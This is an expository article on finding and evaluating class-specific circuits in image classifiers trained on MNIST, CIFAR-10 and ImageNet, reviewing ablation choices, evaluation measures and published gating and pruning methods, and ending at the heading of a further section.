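# Finding the circuits behind individual labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 image classifiers

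## What a class circuit is and how one is tested

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. A circuit is a subset of the network's weights, channels or connections that carries out one of the network's behaviours. A class circuit is a circuit that recognises a single label, such as "cat" among photographs or "8" among handwritten digits. Finding one lets a researcher begin to work out which parts of the network are needed to recognise cats, whether the same parts are used to recognise dogs, and (with more difficulty) whether a second network recognises cats in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from removing parts of the network and measuring how the labels it assigns change.

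Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the idea of circuits in vision networks its present form in *Zoom In*. They examined the weights of InceptionV1, a large photograph classifier, mostly by hand and traced, for example, how a car detector draws on earlier wheel and window detectors. Their circuits explained single features inside the network, whereas a class circuit explains one of the final labels.

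### Two datasets with ten labels each

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits labelled 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each with 28×28 greyscale pixels. CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

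MNIST is much easier to classify than CIFAR-10. LeCun and colleagues report an error rate of 12% on MNIST for a linear classifier, which only takes weighted sums of pixels, and less than 1% for early convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky reports 18% for an early convolutional network, or 11% when he enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images. Later networks do much better. Since weighted sums of pixels are enough to classify 88% of digits correctly, a tiny circuit that recognises an "8" is less surprising than an equally tiny one that recognises a cat.

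### From an image to ten scores

A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers. A CIFAR-10 image enters as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, often 3×3 for each incoming grid. The network slides the filter across the image, multiplies the weights at each position by the values underneath, and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, called a channel, with high values where the local pattern resembles the filter's weights. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, which are the next layer's input.

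Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the step from layer $l-1$ to channel $j$ of layer $l$ as, in slightly simpler notation,

$$A^{l}_{j} = \sum_{i} w^{l}_{j,i} * A^{l-1}_{i} + b^{l}_{j}$$

where $*$ is the sliding operation (convolution), $A^{l-1}_{i}$ is the $i$-th incoming channel and $b^{l}_{j}$ is a constant, the bias. The term $w^{l}_{j,i}$ is a kernel, the slice of filter $j$ that applies to channel $i$. A kernel is therefore the connection between two channels. Each value usually passes next through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero.

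After the last convolution, many networks average each channel to a single number $h_i$. A final linear layer turns these numbers into ten scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_k = \sum_i W_{k,i}\, h_i + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

The network predicts the label with the highest score. Only differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to all ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. A channel can therefore help the network recognise cats by raising the "cat" score or by lowering the "dog" score, and a circuit for "cat" may need both kinds of channel.

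### The choice of unit

A network is a graph whose nodes compute values and whose edges carry them. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit as a subgraph $C$ of this graph $G$ containing the components that a researcher thinks drive the behaviour. The researcher chooses what each node or edge represents. In a layer with 64 incoming channels, 128 outgoing channels and 3×3 kernels, a search over channels (or filters, which is almost the same) has 128 parts to keep or drop, a search over connections has 64 × 128 = 8,192, and a search over single weights has 73,728.

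Coarser units are more likely to combine unrelated functions. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A search over channels has to include or exclude that neuron's channel as a whole, so the circuits for a cat label and a car label would overlap there. A search over connections could in principle separate the two uses by keeping the incoming kernels that respond to whiskers and fur in the cat circuit and those that respond to shiny metal in the car circuit. A search over individual weights is finer still, but it may return thousands of scattered numbers that nobody can interpret as a mechanism.

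Hamblin and colleagues chose kernels for this reason. For one feature in the third convolutional layer of AlexNet, another classifier of photographs, they cut the 12,864 kernels leading up to it to 13. The feature's activations over 2,000 images still correlated highly with the original ones. Correlation is a lenient standard, though, because a circuit that halved every activation would still correlate perfectly. They also either kept each weight at its trained value or set it to zero, and did not retrain the remainder, since retraining could create a mechanism that the full model never had. This rule matters for every method in the field, and methods that learn a mask follow it by freezing the weights and changing only the mask.

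Whether a circuit seems to work at all can also depend on the unit of ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits in language models with at least 410 million parameters kept an accuracy of 35–90% when the experimenters set activations to zero source by source, but at most 0.5% when they did so edge by edge.

### What it means to remove a part

Removing part of a network means replacing its activation with another value, because the rest of the calculation still needs a number there. This is called ablation. The replacement is usually zero, the part's mean activation over a set of images, or its activation on another image.

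Zero is the simplest replacement value, but the channel may never be zero in normal operation. Suppose a channel takes values between 4 and 6 on every image, and a filter in the next layer applies a weight of −2 to it. The filter normally receives about −10 from this channel, and its other weights have adapted to that. Setting the channel to zero removes the −10, which has the same effect as suddenly adding 10 to the filter's input. The ablation was meant to delete information, but it has injected a strong signal. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) raises this problem for single connections, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zero ablation typically takes a network outside its normal range unless training included randomly dropping layers.

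Mean ablation would handle that channel well, since 5 is an ordinary value for it. But a channel that is at 10 on cats and at 0 on the other nine classes has a mean of 1 over a balanced test set, a value it takes on no image. Its usual value is 0, and fixing it at 1 adds a weak cat signal to every image of a truck or frog. Many channels in ReLU networks may be like this, which would help to explain why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing units at their mean did more damage than fixing them at zero. Their networks included a fully connected one on MNIST and an 11-layer convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and they used zero from then on. Neither value is neutral in general, so it makes sense to check what values a channel actually takes.

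The choice of images used to compute the mean matters just as much. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across this reference set and preserves whatever is constant. If the reference set contains only cats, the channel in the last example has a mean of 10, and replacing its activation with that mean leaves the evidence for "cat" fully in place. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the channel does nothing for cats. Including all ten classes in the reference set avoids this mistake.

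The third choice is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on another chosen image, say a truck, and copies the truck's value for the part into the run on the cat. When the other image is drawn at random, this is usually called resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* calls it probably the most principled option, because every inserted value is one the network really produces. However, the mix of cat values in some channels and truck values in others may still be one that no image produces. The experimenter has to repeat the test with many replacement images and average the outcomes, which is different from inserting the average value. Suppose a channel is at 0 on half of the images and at 10 on the other half, and the next layer responds only to values above 6. Inserting the mean of 5 never triggers a response, while inserting values from random images triggers a response half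 of the time.

The test result also depends on where in the layer the experimenter intervenes. Many networks follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel and rescales the result. In these networks, setting a filter's weights and bias to zero gives its channel a constant, generally nonzero value after normalisation.

The choice of ablation can overturn a finding. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits did slightly better on inputs from the same group as those used to extract them, a possible sign of specialised mechanisms. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation (p ≤ 0.028) but in none under mean ablation (p between 0.09 and 0.21). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measures language-model circuits with zero ablation and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary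 value to the model. This evidence comes from language models, and the size of the effect could well be different in small image classifiers, but a circuit result is hard to interpret if the ablation value isn't reported.

### Four measures

Let $f$ be the full model, $f_C$ the model with everything outside circuit $C$ ablated, and $f_{-C}$ the model with only $C$ ablated. Let $D$ be a set of test images and $D_k$ those with label $k$. Let $\hat y(x)$ and $\hat y_C(x)$ be the labels that $f$ and $f_C$ give to image $x$, and let $\mathrm{Acc}_k(g)$ be the share of $D_k$ that a model $g$ labels correctly. The test images should not come from the discovery set, the images used to find the circuit, because the circuit can overfit to them.

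Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model. In its simplest form it is the share of images on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(C) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_C(x) = \hat y(x)\right]$$

A faithful circuit reproduces the full model's mistakes, so if the model labels a cat as a dog, the circuit does too. One can also compare the scores themselves. Hadad and colleagues require the distance $\lVert f_C(x) - f(x)\rVert$ to stay below a tolerance $\delta$. In the strictest version, this must hold for every possible image within a small region, not just for a sample. A class circuit can't reasonably be expected to match all ten scores, so it is fairer to compare its "cat" probability with the model's, or to compare their answers to "cat or not?".

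Sufficiency is accuracy on the label $c$ when only the circuit remains, and necessity is the accuracy that the full model loses on $c$ when only the circuit goes:

$$\mathrm{Suff}_c(C) = \mathrm{Acc}_c(f_C), \qquad \mathrm{Nec}_c(C) = \mathrm{Acc}_c(f) - \mathrm{Acc}_c(f_{-C})$$

A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two groups of channels carry the same evidence for "cat", and either group alone is enough to produce that label. Neither is necessary, because either can be removed without losing the label as long as the other remains. Morcos and colleagues describe how dropout, which switches off random units during training, could produce such copies by favoring networks that store the same information in several places. So a necessity near zero does not refute a circuit, and high sufficiency does not show that the full model relies on that circuit alone.

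Necessity also has to be measured label by label. Morcos and colleagues tested whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more to the network than other units, measuring importance by the loss over all classes. The rank correlation between selectivity and importance was negative on CIFAR-10 (−0.43) and close to zero on MNIST (0.10). Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result for overall accuracy and then looked at single classes. They removed one unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that classifies 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most.

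When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop in accuracy is the average of the class drops, so a 23-point drop on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. With ten classes, the same drop would lower it by 2.3 points, which is easier to notice but still easy to underrate. Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups, choosing at each step the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. After ten removals, the class had lost more than 40% of its accuracy on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference. The 40% figure is probably somewhat inflated because the units were selected by the same measure used to report the result, but the difference from random removal is too large for that to be the whole explanation.

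Specificity is whether all this concerns the circuit's own label and no other. If an experimenter removes the entire first layer, recognition of cats collapses, and the first layer is certainly necessary for cats. It is equally necessary for trucks. One way to put a number on specificity is to subtract the average loss on the other nine labels:

$$\mathrm{Spec}_c(C) = \mathrm{Nec}_c(C) - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq c}\left[\mathrm{Acc}_k(f) - \mathrm{Acc}_k(f_{-C})\right]$$

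When only the circuit remains, it may also output its label for images of other classes. This is measured by the false-positive rate, the share of images without label $c$ that $f_C$ labels $c$.

### The circuit that always outputs "cat"

The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 cats and 9,000 other images. A circuit that outputs "cat" for every image labels all the cats correctly, so its sufficiency is 100%, higher than that of any realistic full model. But it also labels the other 9,000 images as cats. The table compares this circuit with a hypothetical full model and a hypothetical circuit that is somewhat useful. Precision is the share of "cat" outputs that are correct.

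| | Cats labelled "cat" | Others labelled "cat" | Sufficiency or accuracy on cats | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 850 of 1,000 | 150 of 9,000 | 85% | 1.7% | 85% |
| Always "cat" | 1,000 of 1,000 | 9,000 of 9,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Useful circuit | 800 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 80% | 5% | 64% |

The useless circuit, which always answers "cat", has the highest accuracy on cat images. Subtracting the false-positive rate from that accuracy gives the full model 83 points, the useful circuit 75, and the constant circuit 0. Any circuit that ignores the image scores 0 on this scale, whichever label it favours. Because there are nine times as many other images as cats, a circuit with a 5% false-positive rate labels 45 other images as cats for every 100 real cat images.

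A circuit that labels every image "cat" can arise in practice. Suppose an experimenter ablates every channel before the final layer to zero. The scores are then $z_k = b_k$ for all images, so the classifier always predicts the label with the largest bias. If that label is "cat", the empty circuit, with no channels, is 100% sufficient for cats. Less extreme pruning can also shift the scores toward "cat", especially when the method selects parts that raise the "cat" score and uses only cat images to choose them.

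This problem affects how to interpret published results. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for class circuits in ResNet-101, a deep convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ranked the channels by their relevance to a class, repeated the ranking on 1,000 random subsets of the class's images, kept only the channels selected in almost every repetition, and set the rest to zero. With about a third of the channels left, the circuits were 96% accurate on their own class and 1% accurate on images of other classes, compared with 81% and 83% for the full model. On a collection of unusually hard photographs, the circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 9% for the full model.

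Anani and colleagues take the 1% as a sign that the circuit is specific, meaning it has kept what it needs for its own class and nothing that would identify the others. They may be right, but a circuit that always outputs its own label would score similarly, with 100% on its own class and 0% on the others. An accuracy of 1% on other classes means that the circuit rarely finds their correct label, but the wrong label it gives may not usually be its own. The false-positive rate, which measures how often the circuit gives its own label to images of other classes, would separate the two readings. The jump from 9% to 94% is also a reason for some caution, because the circuit must disagree with the model it came from on at least 85% of those photographs, and so is not faithful to the model there.

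### Overlap between two circuits, and how much of it is chance

To compare two circuits $A$ and $B$ in the same network, researchers commonly use intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard coefficient:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no common part. An IoU of 0.5 may look like substantial agreement, but whether it is depends on the size of the circuits. Suppose that each circuit keeps a share $p$ of the network's $n$ parts, at random and independently of the other. A given part is in both with probability $p^2$, and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. Among the parts in the union, the expected share that belongs to both is then

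$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IoU}] \approx \frac{n\,p^2}{n\,(2p - p^2)} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version for ecologists who compare the habitats of two species. For sets with shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected Jaccard similarity is $p_1p_2/(p_1+p_2-p_1p_2)$. This formula is exact under a suitable convention for the case where both sets are empty.

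When two circuits each keep a fraction $p$ of the channels, the IoU expected by chance is about 0.05 at $p = 0.1$, 0.33 at $p = 0.5$, and 0.67 at $p = 0.8$. An IoU of 0.6 between two circuits that each keep 80% of the channels is therefore below chance, while 0.1 between two that each keep 10% is about twice the chance level. With 1,000 channels, the IoU between random 10% circuits would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.016, so an overlap of 0.1 would be unlikely to arise by accident. Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the chance level from the observed IoU, so that positive numbers mean more overlap than chance and negative numbers mean less.

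The maximum IoU is also lower when the two circuits differ in size. If one circuit keeps 20% of the parts and the other keeps 80%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25, even when the small circuit lies entirely inside the large one. Two randomly chosen circuits of these sizes would have an IoU of about 0.19.

The formula assumes that every part is equally likely to be in a circuit, which is often untrue of real circuits. Suppose two layers are the same size, and each circuit keeps 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Each circuit then keeps half of the parts overall, for which the formula gives 0.33. But two random circuits with these proportions would share parts equal to 82% of one layer, and their union would equal 118% of one layer, giving an IoU of 0.69. The chance level must therefore be calculated from each layer's own share. Even this level is easy to exceed, because some channels are active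 on nearly every image and will appear in circuits for all ten labels. A more demanding baseline is the overlap between circuits for different labels in the same network. If two searches for "cat" overlap by 0.5, and a search for "cat" and one for "ship" also overlap by 0.5, the shared parts have little to do with cats. Overlap between two separately trained networks is meaningless until their channels are matched, because channel 17 in one has no particular relation to channel 17 in the other.

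## Channel gates that imitate the full network for one class

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups looked for circuits by attaching a gate to each channel of a trained classifier. A gate is a number that multiplies the channel's output, so a gate of 1 leaves the channel unchanged and a gate of 0 removes it. The network's weights stay frozen while training adjusts the gates, aiming to match the full model's output with as many gates as possible at zero. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the circuit. The method resembles distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs.

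### From single images to whole classes

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, applied this idea to one image at a time. They put a gate on every channel of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers and 4,224 channels in them, and minimised

$$L = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

Here $p_i$ is the full model's probability for label $i$, $q_i$ is the gated network's probability for it, $\lambda_k$ are the gates, and $\gamma = 0.05$. The second term is an L1 penalty, whose gradient stays the same size as a gate shrinks, so it drives unneeded gates all the way to zero. The gates start at 1 and take 30 steps of gradient descent. With the published step size and momentum, a gate that has no effect on the first term reaches zero at step 29, so 30 steps are barely enough. Wang and colleagues kept the set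 of gates with the lowest loss among those that left the predicted label unchanged. If no set did, they reset every gate to 1.

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the average circuit kept 13.5% of VGG-16's channels, compared with 22.4% for AlexNet and 12.0% for ResNet-50 in the supplementary material. The selection rule guarantees that the circuits match the full VGG-16's accuracy of 70.79%. A fairer measure is how often the true label is among the five highest scores, which the rule does not control. This fell only from 89.99% to 88.54%. The removal test provides stronger evidence, since zeroing the 1% of each circuit's channels with the largest gates, about six per image, lowered the full model's accuracy by 34 points. However, these channels can differ between images, so the result does not identify a circuit for a class.

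To find the channels for a whole class, *DRNet* (2019) ran the same search on CIFAR-10 images, averaged the gates of 100 images per class, and kept every channel whose average passed a threshold. To tell two classes apart, it used all channels that passed for either class. A VGG-16 with 33% of its channels separated airplanes from trucks with 98.85% accuracy, compared with 99.00% for the full model. For cats and dogs, 40% of the channels gave 92.20% accuracy, compared with 92.85%. The threshold for VGG-16 was only 0.006, so a channel could pass with a gate of 0.6 on one image and zero on the other 99. *DRNet* also blocked the other eight labels from the output, so these circuits only had to choose between two classes.

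Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, did test rejection. They searched for one circuit per CIFAR-10 class in VGG-16, without training any gates. They scored each channel by multiplying its mean activation on the class by the magnitude of the class score's gradient with respect to that channel. In each of the last six convolutional layers they kept the top 10% of channels, about 52 of 512 per layer, and they kept every channel in the earlier layers. They also set the final layer's ten biases to zero, which prevents an almost empty circuit from favouring a label through its bias alone.

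Averaged over the ten classes, the circuits accepted 98.6% of images of their own class and 11.0% of other images. The cat circuit accepted 95% of cats and 9.6% of other images. These are good results for so few channels and no retraining, but the false-positive rate is high. On the full test set, the average circuit would accept 986 images of its own class and 990 images of other classes. A full model with 94% accuracy has an average false-positive rate of about 0.7%, because its roughly 600 errors are spread over ten labels. The scoring rule may partly explain the circuits' high rate. A channel that is inactive on cats and lowers the "cat" score when it detects a truck gets a score of zero, so the cat circuit loses a channel that helps it reject trucks.

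### One set of gates for one label

Wang, Hu and Su (2019), in *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, trained gates for whole classes. *CHIP* (2019) also learned gates for each class, but one layer at a time, while holding the other layers' gates open. Wang, Hu and Su's method for a class $c$ works as follows.

They run an image $x$ through the full model and take its score for $c$, $z_c(x)$, also called the logit. The sigmoid function turns this score into a number between 0 and 1, which becomes the target $t$. The gated network's score for the same label, $\tilde z_c(x)$, goes through the same function and gives $s$:

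$$t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c(x)}}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tilde z_c(x)}}$$

The loss is the binary cross-entropy between the two numbers, averaged over a set of images $D$, plus the L1 penalty:

$$L(\lambda) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[-t\ln s - (1-t)\ln(1-s)\big] + \gamma\sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

Suppose the full model gives a photograph a "cat" score of 2, so that $t = 0.881$, and the gated network gives it a score of 1, so that $s = 0.731$. The cross-entropy is $-0.881 \ln 0.731 - 0.119 \ln 0.269 = 0.432$. Even a perfect copy would have a cross-entropy of 0.365, because the target is itself uncertain, so the mismatch adds only 0.067. If the network has four gates, set to 1.2, 0.5, 0 and 0, the penalty is $0.05 \times 1.7 = 0.085$ and the total loss is 0.517. With all four gates at 1, the copy is perfect, but the penalty rises to 0.2 and the total loss to 0.565. The smaller circuit therefore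 has the lower loss, even though it copies the full model less exactly.

In each pass through the data, $D$ contains all of the roughly 1,000 training images of the class and an equal number drawn at random from the other classes. This balance keeps the gated network from achieving a low loss by always giving the same score. If all images showed cats, a network that always gave a high "cat" score would have almost the lowest possible loss. If the images came from ImageNet in their usual proportions, only one in a thousand would belong to the class, and a network that always gave a low score would do nearly as well. On a balanced sample, a constant $s = 0.5$ gives a loss of 0.69 per image. Training lasts five passes in batches of 64, or about 160 updates per class. The experimenters then choose the gates with the lowest loss below a sparsity limit of 0.5, which probably means that a circuit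 may keep at most half of the channels.

The sigmoid target can misrepresent the full model's prediction, because the sigmoid depends on the absolute level of the scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between them, so training doesn't determine that level. If an image has a "cat" score of 4 and a "dog" score of 7, the full model gives "dog" about 20 times the probability of "cat", yet the target for the cat gates is 0.98. The gates then learn to copy a confident "cat" that the full model never output. Wang, Hu and Su observe that the full model already separates each class well from the rest, which suggests that such cases are uncommon in their networks, but they don't report how often they occur. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at high scores. If the full model's score is 15 and the circuit's is 6, the loss is only 0.002, so a low loss doesn't mean that the two scores are close.

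### Why copying the model differs from learning the label

Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 method needs an image's true label. The difference from training on true labels is clearest in the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the gated network's score, which is $s - t$. When all gates are 1, the gated network is the full model, so $s - t$ is zero on every image. Only the penalty then moves the gates, and any change that alters the output increases the cross-entropy.

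Suppose the target $t$ is instead the true label $y$, which is 1 for a cat and 0 otherwise, and the full model gives a photograph of a cat a "cat" score of −1, or 0.27 after the sigmoid. The gradient is $0.27 - 1 = -0.73$, so training raises the score even without a penalty, and may do so by closing channels that wrongly lowered the full model's score on that photograph. The resulting circuit recognises cats better than the full model does, so it no longer explains why the full model missed this one. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because choosing among thousands of channels is itself a powerful form of training. The same choice of target arises for binary gates trained on labels and for masks over single weights.

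The gap may be small in practice. The discovery set consists of training images, and a good classifier labels most of these correctly and with confidence, so $t$ and $y$ are often nearly equal. The two methods differ most on images that the full model gets wrong, so a test of faithfulness should include many of these.

A circuit that copies the full model's output may also not be a strict subset of that model, because gates can rescale channels. A gate of 0.5 halves a channel and a gate of 1.2 amplifies it. Gates could go up to 10 in the 2018 version, and Wang and colleagues allowed values above 1 to compensate for activity lost elsewhere. Setting every nonzero gate back to 1 would be a stricter test. The *DRNet* circuits for pairs of labels pass it because their averaged gates only determine which channels run.

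### What the class gates showed

Wang, Hu and Su extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels in AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They represented each circuit as a list of its gate values, grouped the lists into 25 clusters, and plotted them in two dimensions. Labels with related meanings were often grouped together. One group included French loaf, cheeseburger and hot dog, and another included tree frog, iguana and Komodo lizard.

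Independent searches for similar labels found similar gates, which is good evidence that the gates are not arbitrary. It is less clear what this similarity reflects. Another group contained airliner, lighthouse and boathouse, which are different objects but often appear against sky or water, so the gates may follow visual similarity, including the background, more than meaning. The examples are also a selection of the clearest groups, and there is no numerical comparison with a simpler measure, such as how similar the labels' weights are in the final layer.

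More fundamentally, Wang, Hu and Su publish neither the sizes nor the accuracies of the circuits, which they describe as compressed and comparable in performance to the full model. It is therefore still unclear whether each circuit is sufficient for its class, necessary for it, or specific to it. Their numerical evidence comes from two applications.

In the first application, Wang, Hu and Su used the circuits to locate objects. Several existing methods use gradients to map the pixels that matter for a label, and one can draw a box from this map and check it against the object's true position. They computed the map from the label's circuit instead of the full model. The error fell in 16 of 18 combinations of method and network. The largest improvement was from 49.20% to 41.64%, for plain gradients in ResNet-50, and the smallest was 0.3 points. The two increases were also in ResNet-50, from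 47.26% to 50.32% for Deconv and from 42.63% to 45.14% for GradCAM.

Better bounding boxes are useful, but they are weak evidence that a circuit is faithful. If the full model recognises boats partly by the water around them, a faithful circuit should highlight the water too, which would make its box worse. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about localisation tests in general.

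The other application, whose tests include CIFAR-10, is detecting adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. An existing detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between the classifier's internal features for an image and the average features of the nearest class. Wang, Hu and Su computed these averages from the features produced by each class's circuit. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, in percent, for four common attacks on CIFAR-10. This is the chance that the detector ranks a random altered image as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing would score 50.

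| Attack | Trained on this attack: full model | Trained on this attack: class circuits | Trained on FGSM only: full model | Trained on FGSM only: class circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.92 | 99.97 | – | – |
| BIM | 99.59 | 99.17 | 98.91 | 99.11 |
| DeepFool | 91.53 | 91.91 | 78.06 | 82.45 |
| CW | 95.85 | 96.88 | 93.90 | 95.62 |

The circuits do worse in one case, by 0.42 points, when the detector has trained on BIM, an attack that repeats FGSM's single step several times. That doubles the distance from a perfect score. Most of the gains are also small, and without repeated runs it is hard to know which would remain with a new random seed. The gain of 4.4 points on unseen DeepFool attacks looks more substantial, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, the same comparison shows a drop from 81.95 to 77.80. Overall, the circuits' features seem somewhat more useful for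 this task, but that could be true even if the full model recognised each class in some other way.

### Can pruning revive silent channels?

Khakzar and colleagues argue that a small circuit can produce the right output without containing the parts that carried the important information. Their argument concerns single images and begins with neurons whose activation after the ReLU is zero on a given image. They call these neurons dead and treat zero as the absence of a feature.

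Removing one neuron can activate another. Suppose a neuron receives +3 from neuron A and −5 from neuron B. The sum is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If the search removes B, the sum becomes 3 and the neuron is active. The pruned network can then use this neuron to restore the right output, although the neuron contributed nothing to the full model's answer on that image. The search objective depends only on the output and the number of parts, so a circuit that relies on this neuron can score as well as one that the full model uses.

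To show that this can happen, Khakzar and colleagues built a deliberately flawed search. It scores each neuron by $|a \cdot \partial \Phi / \partial a|$, where $a$ is its activation and $\Phi$ is the output, to estimate how much the output would change if the neuron were set to zero. The search then removes the lowest-scoring neuron that is not silent, recomputes all scores and repeats. Silent neurons have zero activation, so they always score zero and would normally be removed first, but this rule keeps them until removing other neurons makes them active. They ran the search on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been silent in the full model.

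The 69% comes from an algorithm designed to fail, so it is evidence that the objective permits bad circuits, but not that ordinary searches find them. The share was about 8% for the 2018 gates when they started at 1, as published. Starting the gates at random values between 0 and 1 led the circuits further from the originally active neurons. This is probably because gates at 1 leave the full model unchanged at the start, so silent neurons are still silent, while random gates alter it before the search begins. Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximise the output of each circuit. Most pruned circuits gave images resembling noise, but those from gates started at 1 did not. They conclude that these circuits still roughly contain the critical neurons, which is a much milder criticism than the general argument might suggest.

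Their alternative is to rank neurons by their contribution in the full model and keep the highest, with no removal in between. One version uses the same score as the faulty search, but computes it only once. The other follows the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its actual value:

$$c = a\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \Phi(\alpha a)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

A silent neuron contributes exactly zero under either version, so it cannot enter the circuit while active neurons with a positive contribution remain. To test the result, Khakzar and colleagues used the selected neurons to find important pixels, deleted those pixels and retrained the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the pixels found this way mattered much more than those found by computing the same scores directly on pixels, and about as much as those found by GradCAM.

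Contribution scores have a limitation too, because they can overlook neurons whose positive and negative effects cancel. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied a neuron in a small MNIST network that is strongly active on images of a 3 but adds little to the score for "3". They split its effect into 16,384 paths through the next two layers and found strong positive and negative paths that nearly cancelled. A ranking by net contribution would discard this neuron, even though removing some of the later neurons could stop its paths from cancelling.

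### How far the objection reaches class gates

The experiment does not apply directly to the gates of Wang, Hu and Su, because "silent" describes a neuron's activity on one image. Over 1,000 images of cats, most channels are probably active at least once. The class gates must also match the full model on about 2,000 images, half of them from other classes, and a revived channel that happens to restore the right score on one image will usually distort the score on others. An accidental circuit is therefore less likely, but still possible.

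A channel that is inactive on images of a class can also matter to that class's circuit. For example, a channel that responds to truck wheels and lowers the "cat" score is inactive on nearly every cat, yet the network may need it to avoid calling trucks cats. Ignoring this channel is reasonable when explaining one photograph of a cat, but a circuit that separates cats from everything else should include it. Measuring contributions only on cats would leave it out, as the scores of Yu and colleagues do. Contributions, including negative ones, should therefore be measured on images of other classes as well.

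The objection still applies, since the loss for class gates also depends only on the output and the size of the gates. A direct test is to run the circuit and the full model on the same new images and count how often a kept channel is active in the circuit but inactive in the full model. Wang, Hu and Su do not report this count or the starting value of their class gates. The starting value matters for gates trained on single images, so its effect would be worth checking here too.

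### A network that predicts the circuit

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, again find a circuit for each image, but try to make the circuits within a class similar. They train a second network, GEN-CNP, which reads the full model's activations on an image and outputs a mask with a 0 or 1 for each neuron. The loss again combines imitation of the full model with a penalty on circuit size. Because one network produces the masks for all images, it can learn what images of a class have in common, and it can give a difficult image a larger circuit.

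On CIFAR-10, these circuits copied the full model more closely than the earlier methods did at the same average size. In VGG-11 they lowered confidence by 9 points on average, against 25 for the 2018 gates and 64 for the simpler of the two contribution scores. All three kept an accuracy of about 92%, so the contribution-based circuits preserved the label but little of the full model's confidence. Circuits for two images of the same class had an average IoU of 40%, against 22% for the 2018 gates. The higher overlap doesn't by itself show progress toward a class circuit, because a generator that gave every image the same mask would reach 100%, and Lin and colleagues give no matching figure for images of different classes.

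In a VGG-11 trained on small ImageNet images, removing the circuits found with gates that started at 1 left accuracy below 0.5%, while removing those found with randomly started gates left it at about 89%. The full model evidently did not rely on the second set of circuits, which supports the warning about random starts. The comparison is less secure because the test used images that the full model had trained on.

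To build a class circuit, Lin and colleagues keep the neurons that appear in a large enough share of the masks for a class, then apply this fixed circuit to other images of that class. In AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the circuit's accuracy was 100% and the full model's was 77.46%, so the two disagreed on more than a fifth of the images. Lin and colleagues suggest that the circuit removes noisy neurons that mislead the full model. But a circuit that always outputs its own label would also reach 100%, and they report no false-positive rate. Circuits built from gates with random starting values reached 100% as well, which makes the score even less informative.

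## Weight masks that show what each CIFAR-10 class uses alone

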